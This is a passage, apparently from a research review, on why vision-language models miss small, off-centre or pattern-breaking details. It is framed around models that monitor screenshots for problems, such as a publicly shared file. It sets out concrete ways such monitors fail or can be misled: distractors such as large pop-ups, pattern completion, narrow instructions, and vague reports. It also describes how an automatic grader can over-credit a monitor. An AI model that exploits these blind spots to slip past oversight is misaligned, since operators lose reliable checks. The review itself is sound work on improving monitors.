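| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.8 | 16.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.5 | 20.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 82.7 | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70.9 | 48.4% |

These F1 scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. The test mixes photographs with synthetic images, and the researchers appear to have calculated F1 for each image instead of each feature, which gives common answers such as "colour" more weight. Still, a score near 90 is hard to reconcile with the claim that VLMs can't see the obvious. All five models date from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones.

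GPT-5's poor boxes could mean that it identified what was different but couldn't locate it, or that it was bad at writing coordinates, which some models are trained to do much more than others. Either way, a monitor that correctly reports an unusual icon may point the human reviewer to the wrong part of the screen.

Training can also help. In *Saliency-R1*, Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026) raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on the synthetic images from 49.1 to 63.7. They first trained it on worked examples of reasoning about images, which accounted for eight points of the gain. They then rewarded it for correct answers and for drawing on the parts of an image that people had marked as relevant to the question. Earlier, Dahou and colleagues had less success when they trained four small models on a million synthetic examples. The models scored only 16 to 19 on detection, and the researchers concluded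 that current designs and training methods were unsuited to the task. But a model that gives the same answer for every synthetic image would score about 17, so these models may have learned to repeat one answer rather than to compare the items.

Wu and colleagues let a model of the same size zoom in, outline edges and exaggerate colours, and trained it to check its answers. Its F1 on their test rose from 65.0 to 84.2. Models given the tools without this training had mixed results. Claude Sonnet 4 drew better boxes with them, but its F1 fell from 82.5 to 66.1.

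### Descriptions that fit several objects

Noticing a difference is of little use to a human reviewer if the model's report doesn't mention it. In the study by Ma and colleagues, VLMs had to describe one object in a photograph so that another person could find it. The study also measured whether the descriptions worked. Listeners saw the unmarked photograph, read a description and either clicked on the object they thought it referred to or said that nothing matched or that several objects did.

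Listeners found the right object from 59.8% of GPT-4o's descriptions, compared with 92.2% of people's spoken descriptions and 89.3% of their written ones. The most common complaint about GPT-4o's descriptions, in 24% of cases, was that several objects matched. Its descriptions worked 83.3% of the time when the photograph contained only one object of its kind, but only 48.1% of the time when there were others. People's spoken descriptions still worked 91.7% of the time when there were others. So the model usually recognised the object but often failed to mention what set it apart. Telling GPT-4o to be brief lowered its overall success rate to 51.7%.

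A monitor could make the same mistake. It could look at the screenshot of the file-storage program and correctly report that "a file in the list is open to the public", but if the list has 40 files, the reviewer still has to find the public one.

Ma and colleagues then tested directly whether salience affects the choice of words. They drew simple images of two objects, one of which could always be described as the smaller, the lighter, the left or the square one. They kept that object the same and changed the other in steps, for example to increase the difference in lightness. People chose the most natural description for each image. The researchers calculated the probability of each description for three LLaVA models.

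As a difference became more salient, people became much more likely to mention it, while the models' probabilities changed less. A model that was generally drawn to whatever stands out should have reacted at least as strongly as people. However, the probability of a word like "small" also depends on how common it is in the training text, so the weaker response might come from the language model rather than from poor vision. The LLaVA models were also weaker than GPT-4o, which the researchers did not include in this test.

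### An automatic listener that favours prominent objects

Because human listeners are expensive, researchers often use a model in their place. Ma and colleagues used CogVLM-Grounding, which takes a description and draws a box around the object described. They observed that it often seemed to select the most prominent object instead of using the description to identify the right one.

Their example is a photograph of several chocolate cookies. GPT-4o described the target as a single chocolate cookie with a crackled surface, but human listeners said this fitted more than one. The automatic listener still chose the right cookie, apparently because it was the largest, so the exchange seemed to succeed even though the description had not singled out the target.

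The researchers did not measure how often this happens, and a preference for prominent objects can't be the listener's only weakness. Whatever the reason, the automatic listener is a poor substitute for people. It found the right object from just 64.6% of people's spoken descriptions. Across all the spoken descriptions, it agreed with human listeners about success or failure 65.0% of the time, compared with the 62.3% expected by chance given their success rates. On GPT-4o's descriptions, agreement was 62.0%, compared with 48.3% by chance.

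The cookie example still points to a risk in using one VLM to grade another. If the grader interprets a monitor's vague report as referring to the most prominent problem on the screen, it may credit the monitor with a detail the report never mentioned.

People and models both use what they have seen before to work out what a description refers to. *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models* (Tan, Prystawski and colleagues, 2025) tested four open VLMs on conversations from a game in which players describe abstract shapes to one another over several rounds. The models had to pick the right shape from 12. Without any earlier conversation, they scored only slightly above the chance level of 8%, and people did much better. After seeing enough earlier rounds from the same game, with the correct answers, the models reached about 80%. With rounds from other games, they reached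 only 30% to 50%.

Performance also stayed low when the researchers removed the earlier rounds about the same shape. The models seem to have learned which phrases went with which shape, and they could do that without seeing the shapes more clearly. By analogy, showing a monitoring model labelled screenshots from the same program might help it with icons in those examples but do little for a warning it has never seen.

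### Completing a repeated pattern

Web pages often contain stacks of equally wide boxes, called "cards", or menus with every item in the same font size. In *Pattern over Pixels*, Nguyen, Chaparro and Mastropaolo (2026) tested what VLMs do when one item breaks the pattern. They took 30 real web pages and changed the width of one card or the font size of one piece of text to 80%, 90%, 110% or 120% of its normal value. They then gave the model a screenshot of the altered page and part of its HTML code, with the altered value blanked out, and asked it to fill in the blank.

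The researchers divided the answers into correct ones, answers of 100%, and other errors. An answer of 100% matches the neighbouring items and is always wrong, because every test image contains a deviation. The bias rate is the share of answers that follow the pattern in this way:

bias rate = number of answers equal to 100% / number of all answers

Each model saw 360 images with an altered card and 360 with altered text.

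| Model | Cards: correct | Cards: bias rate | Text: correct | Text: bias rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 68.6% | 26.4% | 13.9% | 70.6% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 8.3% | 69.4% | 10.3% | 66.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.4% | 81.9% | 0.8% | 96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.1% | 83.3% | 8.9% | 79.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.4% | 87.8% | 5.6% | 88.1% |
| Average | 21.2% | 69.8% | 7.9% | 80.2% |

Opus 4.6 is a strong programming model, yet it followed the pattern in almost nine out of ten cases. The researchers ran the test in March 2026 on models that were current then, so the weakness persisted beyond the models in the original odd-one-out study.

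The pattern can also come from a simple drawing. Vo and colleagues, who introduced the bias rate, asked VLMs to count the shapes or marks in one cell of a patterned grid. Only 22.4% of answers were correct, while 43.5% matched the count suggested by the surrounding cells.

Smaller deviations produced more bias. For cards, the average bias rate was 50.7% at 80% of normal width and 69.3% at 90%. Opus 4.6's rate was 71.1% at 80% and 96.7% at 110%. For text, the average was 69.8% at 80% and 88.2% at 90%. If the text is normally 16 pixels high, a 10% change is only 1.6 pixels, which people could easily miss too. The study has no human scores and no legibility control, so it does not show how many of the deviations were large enough for the models to make out.

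Visibility explains only part of the bias. Cards at 110% differ from their neighbours by as much as cards at 90%, but the average bias rate was 82.2% for the wider cards and 69.3% for the narrower ones. A card wider than 100% sticks out of its container, which web designers rarely intend, so the models may have been less likely to choose that answer. Deviations in the middle of a stack produced less bias (61.7%) than those at either end (73.8%), perhaps because a card with a neighbour on each side is easier to compare.

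Covering parts of the page with eight opaque rectangles raised the average bias rate by about four percentage points for cards and two for text. The rectangles took up less than 2% of the image, so the result is weak evidence of how a large pop-up would affect the rate. The rectangles may also have hidden part of the altered item in some images.

The task encouraged models to follow the pattern. The code they were given set the neighbouring items to 100%, and the instruction was to fill in the value to "recreate" the pattern in the page's design. This could reasonably be read as a request for consistency. Without the code, or with an instruction to look for exceptions, the bias rate might be much lower.

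### Seeing the exception and leaving it out

In one case, Sonnet 4.6 estimated a card's width at about 118% of normal, worked out that the answer should be 120%, and then answered 100% to match the other cards. To find out how common this was, Nguyen and colleagues had another model classify all 237 biased answers that came with written reasoning. The classifier agreed with the researchers' own labels on 29 of 30 examples.

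In 59% of these answers, the model wrote that the altered item looked the same as its neighbours. In 26%, it mentioned only the code, and in the remaining 15%, it noted the difference but still gave the answer that fit the pattern. For Opus 4.6, that last share was 45%, or 10 of only 22 answers. The three models whose reasoning the researchers could read gave about 3,800 biased answers, so the written explanations cover around 6% of them and may not be typical. A model's account of what it saw also may not reflect how it reached its answer.

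Following the pattern rather than weak visual evidence is sometimes sensible. Suppose that 99 out of 100 cards on ordinary pages match their neighbours, and that the visual evidence is 20 times as likely if this card differs as it is if the card matches. The odds of a difference are then 20 to 99, a probability of about 17%, so the matching value, 100%, is still the best single guess. If the difference is subtler and the evidence is only three times as likely, the probability drops to about 3%.

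That policy suits someone rebuilding a typical web page, but it is dangerous in a monitor, which is meant to find exceptions. If there is a 17% chance that a file of customer records is open to the public, the monitor should raise an alarm or look more closely, even though the file is probably private.

More reasoning may help. GPT-5.3 Instant answered without reasoning in 56% of cases, and 93% of those answers followed the pattern, compared with about 40% when it did reason. But the model determined when reasoning was used, and it may have reasoned mainly when the deviation was easy to see. Its accuracy also levelled off at about 21%, so many of the answers that did not follow the pattern were still wrong.

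### Too much weight on large objects, too little on small differences

These results are consistent with the object-removal findings. Those experiments measured how much a description depends on an object, whereas the odd-one-out and web-page tests require the model to compare similar objects. A van can dominate a model's description of a street scene without the model comparing it with anything.

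Large objects have an advantage because they occupy more visual tokens, but this also does little to help an odd item among similar ones. Suppose one circle in a grid of 49 has twice the area of the others. If every visual token has the same score, the odd circle receives 2/50, or 4%, of the weight that goes to the circles. People notice the odd circle because it differs from its neighbours, but a VLM has to learn to give such differences higher scores.

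The model's attention may even make the odd circle harder to detect. According to *Human-Like Attention?*, attention in vision transformers, a common type of encoder, often behaves more like grouping by similarity than a goal-directed search. Grouping could blend an unusual item into neighbours that closely resemble it. This would fit the results on repeated patterns, though none of these experiments tested it.

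The findings on contrast are harder to reconcile. In the object-removal study, models were too sensitive to high-contrast objects, although this was its least certain result. The best models in the odd-one-out tests handled strong colour contrasts almost perfectly and had trouble only with weak ones. Models may therefore overreact to strong contrasts and miss faint ones. The LLaVA models' flat response in the two-object test doesn't fit this pattern well, but that test measured their choice of words.

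The two weaknesses would lead a monitoring model to make different errors. For example, the screenshot of the file-storage program might show a long list of files, all with closed padlocks except one.

| Weakness | When the monitor should miss the open padlock | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Too much weight on large objects | When a pop-up or other large item is on the screen | Removing the large item |
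| Too little sensitivity to small differences | Even on an uncluttered screen, if the two icons look alike | A clearer icon, such as one in a different colour |
| Completing the pattern | When many closed padlocks surround the open one | Showing that row without its neighbours |

The last row also matters for testing whether a model reports what it expects instead of what it sees. Moving the icon into an unfamiliar program removes the expectations the model learned in training, but 39 closed padlocks on the same page can create a new expectation. The test needs a version in which the neighbouring icons don't form a pattern.

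False alarms can also help show why a monitor misses things. A monitor that gives large objects too much weight should sometimes raise an alarm about a harmless but striking pop-up. One that fills in what it expects to see should raise few false alarms on ordinary screens, where its expectations are usually right, so its operator could wrongly take the lack of alarms as evidence that it is accurate.

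## Why small objects get lost: size bias, attention and resolution

Comparing a model's input with its answer can show that the model missed a detail, but not where in the model the detail was lost. For example, the vision encoder's output might contain no usable information about a sharing icon in a screenshot, or that information might reach the language model but not affect the answer. Researchers have looked for the loss at both stages, mostly in open models whose internal calculations they can inspect.

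### Size bias in the encoder

Much of this work concerns CLIP, a model that OpenAI published in 2021, and its variants. CLIP's image encoder and text encoder learn from captioned images to produce similar vectors for an image and its caption. Many versions summarise the image in a class token, an extra token that gathers information from all the patches through attention. Several open VLMs, including LLaVA-1.5, use a CLIP image encoder, so they could inherit its biases.

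In *CLIP Under the Microscope*, Abbasi, Nazari and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's image vector represents large and small objects equally well. They used 3D software to make images that each contained one large object and three small ones, then compared each image's vector with the vectors for pictures of single objects. Across seven CLIP-type models, the large object was the closest match 60% to 87% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if size made no difference. The bias persisted when simple geometric shapes replaced the everyday objects.

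The effect was much weaker in natural photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. A picture of the largest object was the closest match to the photograph only 37% to 44% of the time, rising to 45% to 51% when object names were used instead of pictures. Part of the drop may be noise, since the single-object pictures came from a different dataset and noisy matches would push every share towards 25%. Large objects in photographs also tend to be central and in focus, so size may not explain all of the remaining preference.

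Abbasi and colleagues attribute the bias to large objects covering more patches, which should give them more influence on the class token. To test this, they used images of three objects and added up the class token's attention to each object's patches. Larger objects received more attention in total, but they would have done so even if every patch had received the same amount. The result is consistent with the explanation, but it doesn't show that the class token attends more to each patch of a large object, or that the extra attention causes the retrieval errors.

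Training data is another possible explanation. The researchers found that captions in CLIP's training data often mention larger objects earlier, and that CLIP's text encoder gives the most weight to whatever comes first. They think the image encoder's bias caused the text encoder's. The reverse is also possible, since captions that mention the large object first could train the image encoder to concentrate on it.

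*Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar preference in CLIP for the most "iconic" object. When CLIP had to identify every type of object in COCO photographs, its mean average precision, a measure of how well it ranks the right labels above the wrong ones, was 36.9%. The researchers had expected 65.8%, based on how often its first choice was right. Some of the shortfall may come from their scoring, which made the 80 labels compete for a total probability of one, so a high probability for "dog" left little for "ball". Their remedy includes running CLIP on random crops of the image, in which small objects take up more space and the main object is often missing.

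### Centre bias in the encoder

An object's position matters too. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (Chew, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 CLIP-type models on photographs of an object on, under or beside a piece of furniture. The models had to choose the best of four descriptions, which named the object, the furniture, both, or something else. The correct answer was always "both". The study counted objects on the furniture as central and those under or beside it as off-centre.

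Every model did worse with the off-centre objects. The smallest gap was 17.5 percentage points, for the larger of two OpenAI CLIP models (94.2% against 76.7%), and the largest was 56 points, for a version of EVA02 (89.5% against 33.5%). Eight of the 17 models scored below 25% on the off-centre photographs, which is worse than guessing, so they must have consistently chosen a wrong answer, perhaps the furniture alone.

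An object under a chair may also be darker or partly hidden, so these photographs don't isolate the effect of position. Chew and colleagues therefore pasted small pictures of the same size onto textured backgrounds, in the middle or around the edge. The models still did worse at the edge. Making the pictures larger raised accuracy but did not eliminate the difference.

The loss seems to happen when the encoder summarises the image. In one photograph, the class token attended mainly to a table, while other tokens attended to a bottle and an electrical socket near the edge. In another example, researchers split the summary vector into a weighted list of words. "Dog" was near the top of the list when the dog was in the middle of the picture, but not when it was at the edge. These are individual examples, but they suggest that the patch tokens can retain an object that the summary loses.

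The researchers also tried two remedies that need no retraining. In the first, a separate model finds objects and draws red boxes around them. With the boxes, the off-centre score of the EVA02 model with the 56-point gap rose from 33.5% to 73.5%, but the smaller OpenAI model's score fell from 31.9% to 21.8%. Red boxes had similarly mixed effects on larger VLMs in the odd-one-out tests.

The second remedy, applied in the encoder's last layer, sets the class token's attention to itself to zero and scales up its attention to the patches so that the weights still add up to one. Chew and colleagues describe this as more consistent than the boxes. However, the rescaling multiplies every patch's weight by the same factor, so central patches still get more weight than those at the edge. If this remedy helps, some of the bias probably lies in the information the class token gathered in earlier layers.

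### What the patch tokens keep

A bias in the summary has less effect on a VLM that doesn't use the summary, such as LLaVA-1.5, which passes all 576 patch tokens to its language model. *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (Li, Koh and Du, 2024) compared LLaVA-1.5 with the CLIP model that supplies its encoder. Both used the same encoder weights, so any difference between them had to come from what happened after encoding.

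One test used pairs of photographs that differed only in whether one object was to the left or right of another. A model had to match both photographs to their captions, and random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. CLIP succeeded on 1.9% of pairs and LLaVA-1.5 on 93.2%. The researchers then trained a version of LLaVA-1.5 that received only the class token. It scored 8.7%, compared with 68.9% for a version trained the same way with the patch tokens. Training CLIP further on LLaVA's data didn't help, so the data alone cannot account for the difference.

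The advantage was smaller on MMVP, a test of visual details such as orientation and number, where LLaVA-1.5 scored 36% and CLIP 14%. Neither test concentrates on small objects, and a patch token can't preserve an icon that has shrunk to a few pixels. But the results limit what the CLIP studies imply for monitors, because VLMs' excess sensitivity to large and central objects in scene descriptions need not come from CLIP's class token. That token's bias is a more direct concern where an operator uses CLIP itself, for example to select video frames for a VLM to examine. A frame could then be passed over because the relevant object is near its edge.

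### Attention to the right place, and still a wrong answer

Once the patch tokens reach the language model, it could fail to report a small object because it attends to something else, or because the tokens for the object's location contain too little detail. Zhang and colleagues tried to tell these explanations apart. They sorted 4,370 questions about text in photographs, taken from the TextVQA dataset, by how much of the image the answer occupied.

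The researchers then cropped the area around the answer, enlarged it, and gave it to the model along with the original photograph. The table compares accuracy with and without the crop for "small" answers, which covered less than 0.5% of the image, and "large" ones, which covered at least 5%.

| Model | Small: photograph only | Small: crop added | Large: photograph only | Large: crop added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
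| BLIP-2 | 12.1% | 55.8% | 36.3% | 45.7% |
| InstructBLIP | 21.8% | 69.6% | 45.3% | 53.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 39.4% | 70.0% | 50.7% | 57.0% |
| Qwen-VL | 56.4% | 70.4% | 68.6% | 71.1% |
| GPT-4o | 65.8% | 75.6% | 69.2% | 71.7% |

All five models gained more from the crop when the answer was small. With the crop, four of them did better on small answers than on large ones, so harder questions alone don't explain the gap between the two. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the gap was already much narrower for GPT-4o than for BLIP-2. The sharing icon takes up less than 0.03% of the screen, far below the 0.5% limit for small answers.

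To find out where the models were attending, the researchers measured how much attention the first token of the answer paid to each part of the photograph. Raw attention is hard to interpret because some tokens receive a lot of it whatever the question. They therefore divided it by the attention that the same part received under a generic instruction, "Write a general description of the image":

relative attention = *A*(*x*, *q*) / *A*(*x*, *q′*)

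Here *A* is the attention to one part of the image, *x* is the image, *q* is the question and *q′* is the generic instruction. A relative attention of 3 means that the question tripled the attention to that part. The researchers then calculated an attention ratio by dividing the total relative attention inside the box that contained the answer by the average total for all boxes of the same size in the image. A ratio above 1 means that the correct box received more relative attention than average.

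In all four open models, the average ratio was well above 1 in most layers, and it was about as high for wrong answers as for right ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models "know where to look" but can't make out what is there.

This is evidence against salience competition as the cause of those errors. If a prominent sign elsewhere in the photograph had drawn the model's attention, the correct box should have received less attention when the answer was wrong. Cropping helped even though the original photograph, with its distractors, was still part of the input, which also points to poor resolution.

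### Why the attention evidence is weak

Relative attention is a poor way to detect salience competition, because the division cancels out much of the effect of salience. Suppose the icon's share of attention rises from 0.2% under the generic instruction to 0.6% under a question about file sharing, while the pop-up's falls from 40% to 36%. The icon's relative attention is 3 and the pop-up's is 0.9, so the model appears to be attending to the right place. But the pop-up receives 60 times as much attention. Relative attention shows that the question moved attention towards the icon, but doesn't show whether the icon received enough.

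The comparison with boxes of the same size is also lenient, because many of those boxes contain sky, wall or pavement. A model that attended to all the writing in a photograph, without picking out the relevant word, would probably have a ratio above 1. A stricter test would compare the correct box only with other boxes that contain writing.

High attention to a region also does not prove that the answer depended on what was there. In the object-removal experiments, one model's attention tended to peak on the less important objects. The ratios are also averages over thousands of questions, so the model may still have attended to the wrong place in a sizeable minority of its errors.

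The cropping results are stronger evidence because they come from changing the input. However, adding a crop both sharpens the region containing the answer and gives it more visual tokens. LLaVA-1.5 turns the photograph into 576 tokens and the crop into another 576, most of which may cover that region. The region then goes from a handful of tokens to a large share of the total, which would help it compete with distractors.

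### Detail, size and distractors

*Exploring Perceptual Limitation of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, helps to separate these effects. The researchers tested how well five open models read numbers on a white background. They first varied the amount of detail while keeping the numbers the same size. Accuracy improved rapidly until the digits had the detail of text in font size 8, roughly eight pixels high, and then levelled off. The threshold was the same for all five models, and close to the point where people can read the digits.

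The researchers then enlarged the digits up to 5.5 times while keeping the level of detail the same. This added no information, but BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and Fuyu-8B became more accurate. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy changed relatively little. Qwen-VL-Chat, which had trained on about 25 million text-reading examples, did not need the larger digits.

This improvement suggests that some models need an object to cover several patches before they can read it, even if a person could read it at the smaller size. Salience competition can't explain the improvement, since the background was blank, and neither can a lack of detail. Checking that people can recognise an icon in the shrunken screenshot therefore doesn't guarantee that the model can. The Qwen result suggests that suitable training can remove the problem.

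The study also found that adding distractors or moving the target to a different part of the image can lower accuracy, so resolution is not the whole explanation. The distractors were other numbers, so they may have confused the models by resembling the target rather than by standing out. In TextVQA, the images with the smallest answers contained about 15 other pieces of text on average, compared with about 8 for those with the largest answers. The difference in accuracy between small and large answers in that dataset therefore reflects both the size of the answer and the amount of competing text.

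A cleaner experiment would add a crop taken from the shrunken image, which would give the target more tokens but no more detail. Comparing it with a crop from the original would show how much of the benefit came from legibility.

### Letting the model choose the crop

A person who can mark the right area on a screenshot doesn't need a monitoring model to find it. Zhang and colleagues therefore used the model's own attention to choose the crop. Their software slides windows of several sizes over the map of relative attention, selects one whose total attention is high and stands out from its surroundings, and adds the enlarged area to the model's input.

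| LLaVA-1.5 | Photograph only | Crop chosen by relative attention |
|---|---|---|
| TextVQA (writing in photographs) | 47.8% | 55.2% |
| V\* (small targets in large images) | 42.4% | 62.3% |
| GQA (general questions) | 60.5% | 61.0% |
| VQAv2 (general questions) | 75.6% | 76.5% |

The automatic crop took about a second on a graphics processor and did not lower accuracy on the general questions, most of which concern larger objects. InstructBLIP also improved on V\*, from 35.6% to 42.4%. On TextVQA, a crop around the known answer would raise LLaVA-1.5's average to about 64%, and the automatic crop achieved somewhat less than half of that gain. So the attention maps were useful, but they often missed the best area or included too much around it.

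The result on V\* also qualifies the claim that models know where to look. Its images are so large that the researchers divided them into blocks smaller than 1024 by 1024 pixels and computed a separate attention map for each. Without this step, LLaVA-1.5 scored only 47.6% and lost most of its gain. Shrinking the whole image to 336 pixels evidently left the target too faint for the attention map to locate. Poor resolution can therefore prevent a model from locating an object as well as from recognising it.

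In a screenshot of the file-storage program, a quick first pass over a small version may also fail to show which part needs a closer look. Dividing the full-size screenshot into overlapping tiles and checking each one avoids guessing, but it takes more calls to the model and may separate an icon from the file name that explains it. Zhang and colleagues found that cropping helped least with questions about counting or relations between objects, because their method enlarges only one area.

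Models can also learn to zoom for themselves, as Wu and colleagues' small model did for the odd-one-out test. Models that had the same tools without the training got mixed results, which suggests that having a zoom function doesn't ensure a model will use it well.

### When people can't see the target either

People also struggle with small targets, and how they compare with models depends on how they view the image. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared answers from 153 people, collected under controlled conditions, with those of 20 models. In the easiest condition, participants read the question first and looked at the image for as long as they liked, but they could not zoom in, and the images were at most 6.7 inches wide.

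On V\*, participants chose the right answer from two options only 60.6% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. V\*'s creators reported 98.95% for people on the full set of questions with the original options. On one V\* question, 13 of the 14 generative VLMs answered correctly, but no more than two of five people did in any viewing condition. Kang and colleagues suggest that the targets may have been too small to make out on the screen.

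The strongest models no longer miss small objects that everyone sees. They can receive more detail than a person looking at a small picture, so a comparison with humans is fairer if the people can enlarge the image.

Kang and colleagues also cut the number of visual tokens that Qwen2.5-7B used for each image from 1,280 to 16, and its accuracy fell from 88% to 76%. Because each question had two options, this 80-fold reduction removed about a third of the model's margin over guessing. Many benchmark questions can evidently be answered from a very coarse image. An operator who tests a low-token setting on ordinary questions could therefore conclude that it is nearly as good as the full setting and overlook its effect on small icons.

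### How the question marks relevant objects

*Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (Song, Lepori and Pavlick, 2026) provides better evidence than attention weights do that a VLM's internal state distinguishes relevant objects from irrelevant ones. The study put the question before the image in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, so the language model could adjust each visual token to the question as it processed the image.

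Their main images each contained three coloured shapes, and the questions asked how many shapes had a certain property, whether any did, or which shape was above or beside another. For each layer, the researchers trained a simple classifier to judge from an object's visual tokens whether the question was about that object. The classifier did no better than chance in the early layers but was much more accurate in the middle and late ones. When the text before the image contained no question, or only described the objects, the classifier stayed at chance in every layer.

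A classifier can detect information that the model never uses, so Song and colleagues also changed the model's internal values directly. They took the values for an object when the question was about it, subtracted the values for the same object when the question wasn't about it, and averaged the differences over many images. The resulting vector marks relevance. If the model uses this information, adding the vector to an irrelevant object's tokens, or subtracting it from a relevant object's, should change the answer.

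For example, a model might correctly report one green shape, then report two after the researchers added the mark to a blue cross. Such changes succeeded about 60% of the time for counting and nearly always for the other two tasks, much more often than with random vectors of the same length. A mark derived from one task usually worked in the others, and marks derived from coloured shapes also worked in photographs.

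This shows that language can make a visual object relevant inside the model whatever the object looks like, but the mechanism might not help the model notice the sharing icon. The shapes were easy to see, and the 100 photographs each had at most four labelled objects, spaced well apart and without clutter. The mark also acts on tokens that the encoder has already produced, so it can't restore lost detail.

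It could help to diagnose a miss, though. If the icon's tokens carry the mark and the answer is still wrong, the model has located the icon but failed to read or report it. If the mark is on the pop-up instead, salience competition becomes a more likely cause. This diagnosis would require access to the model's internals, and nobody has yet tried it on cluttered screens. An operator could more simply test whether placing the rule before the screenshot improves detection, since in many models text can't influence the visual tokens that come before it.

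### Visual errors in current models

The strongest models of late 2026 answer most simple visual questions correctly, but they are still least reliable at vision. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in groups of four close variants. Besides measuring ordinary accuracy, they estimated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

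The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt but met the stricter standard in only 86% of groups on average. The next table gives the stricter score for two kinds of question.

| Model | Mathematics and rule-following | Vision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 70.3% | 26.1% |
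| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 46.5% | 4.1% |

Models differ much more on vision, which matters to an operator who wants to use one of the cheaper models at the bottom of the table.

Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. About 58% of the questions came with an image, so visual errors are overrepresented, but by less than one might assume from the 73% alone. An AI judge assigned the causes, and a second AI judge agreed in 84% of cases. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one earlier model had answered wrongly, so the error rates do not apply to everyday images.

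More reasoning helped much less with vision than with text. When the researchers reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its score on the stricter measure fell by 42.4 points for mathematics and rule-following but only 3.1 points for vision. Additional reasoning can correct a calculation error, but it works from the visual tokens the model already has. The models had no tools in this test, so they could not zoom in to get more visual tokens.

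The two largest causes of error were misjudging a position, direction or path, at 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounting, at 23%. Small size was not one of the main causes. In 16% of the failures, the error involved an object partly hidden or overlapped by another. Zooming would not necessarily fix these errors, since automatic cropping also helped least with counting and relations.

Repeating the question only partly helps. On average, about half of the shortfall on the stricter measure came from questions that a model got wrong in all six attempts. Different models also tend to fail on the same questions. In one group about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant but had little trouble with the other three. A second monitor from another company may therefore add less protection than you would expect from its accuracy.

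Two other recent benchmarks also found failures of visual perception. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), which tests intuitive judgements about images, missing a decisive visual cue was the most common cause of failure, accounting for 21% of 8,573 failures. When five or more models failed a task, most of them usually failed for the same reason. *HumanSightBench* (2026) contains 2,876 tests of basic perception. Before its creators added GPT-6 Astra to the comparison, all eight models failed the same 16% of these tests in all three attempts.

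A model may miss a cue because it is too small, hidden, overshadowed by something more salient, or visible but seemingly unimportant. None of these benchmarks varies a target's size separately from its distractors, so they cannot show how much of the remaining error comes from salience bias.

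## How a narrow instruction hides a visible hazard

A narrow instruction can lead a monitor to leave out something it could have reported. This resembles inattentional blindness, in which people busy with one task miss an unexpected object in plain view.

### Gorillas in a ball game and a chest scan

In *Gorillas in our midst*, Simons and Chabris (1999) showed 192 people a 75-second video of two teams passing basketballs, one in white shirts and the other in black. Each viewer counted the passes made by one team. Partway through, a woman in a gorilla suit or a woman with an open umbrella walked through the game for five seconds. Nearly half of the viewers (46%) did not notice her. In an earlier version of the experiment, people who watched without counting always noticed the woman with the umbrella.

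Viewers missed more when the task was harder. When they counted all passes together, 64% noticed the event, compared with 45% when they kept separate counts of bounced and aerial passes. Viewers were also more likely to notice the black gorilla when its colour matched the team they were following than when it stood out from that team. Of those following the black team, 58% noticed it, compared with only 27% of those following the white team.

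Making the gorilla more conspicuous had little effect. In an extra test, it stopped among the players, faced the camera and thumped its chest, and 50% of viewers noticed it, compared with 42% for the ordinary gorilla. With 12 viewers in each group, the test could have missed a moderate effect. In *The visible gorilla*, Wallisch, Mackey and colleagues (2023) found that unexpected objects are noticeable when they move fast, not when they are physically salient.

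Experts also miss visible things when they are looking for something else. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, asked 24 radiologists to look for lung nodules in chest scans. The last scan contained a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and 83% of the radiologists missed it. Other experiments have used unexpected objects that, unlike a gorilla, matter medically. Hults and colleagues (2024), in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, found five papers on radiology, in which the unexpected objects included a large breast mass.

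### Measuring the gap in AI models

Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, looked for a similar effect in language models and VLMs. Each test item contained something the model had to report on and a hazard or other object that the task did not mention. The model received the item once with a narrow instruction and once with an open one. For each item, the inattentional gap is

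gap = *R*(open) − *R*(narrow)

*R* is 1 if the model reports the unmentioned object and 0 if it doesn't. The average gap covers only items with *R*(open) = 1, so it is the share of objects reported under the open instruction that the model leaves out under the narrow one.

The open instruction serves as a reportability control. *Your AI can't see gorillas* (2025), an informal test from the previous year, illustrates why one is necessary. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet analysed a dataset whose scatter plot forms a picture of a gorilla. Neither model recognised the gorilla in response to an open instruction ("What do you notice?"), even when given the plot as an image. Someone who had tested the models only with a narrow question might have blamed the question for the miss.

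### Written radiology cases

Shin's first study, which used only text, combined eight descriptions of a lung nodule with eight critical findings to make 64 scenarios. One of the findings was tension pneumothorax, in which air trapped around a lung can quickly become fatal. The open instruction was to report all clinically significant findings, the focused one was to give a detailed work-up of the nodule, and the strict one was to report on the nodule and nothing else. The table shows how often each model reported the critical finding.

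| Model | Open | Focused | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 100% | 8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | about 100% | 9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 100% | 48% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 100% | 53% | 0% |

The strict results are not very informative, because the models did what they were told. The focused results are more worrying, because a model asked for a detailed work-up of a nodule is still free to mention a collapsed lung. The test also used no images, so neither poor resolution nor a visually striking distractor can explain the omissions.

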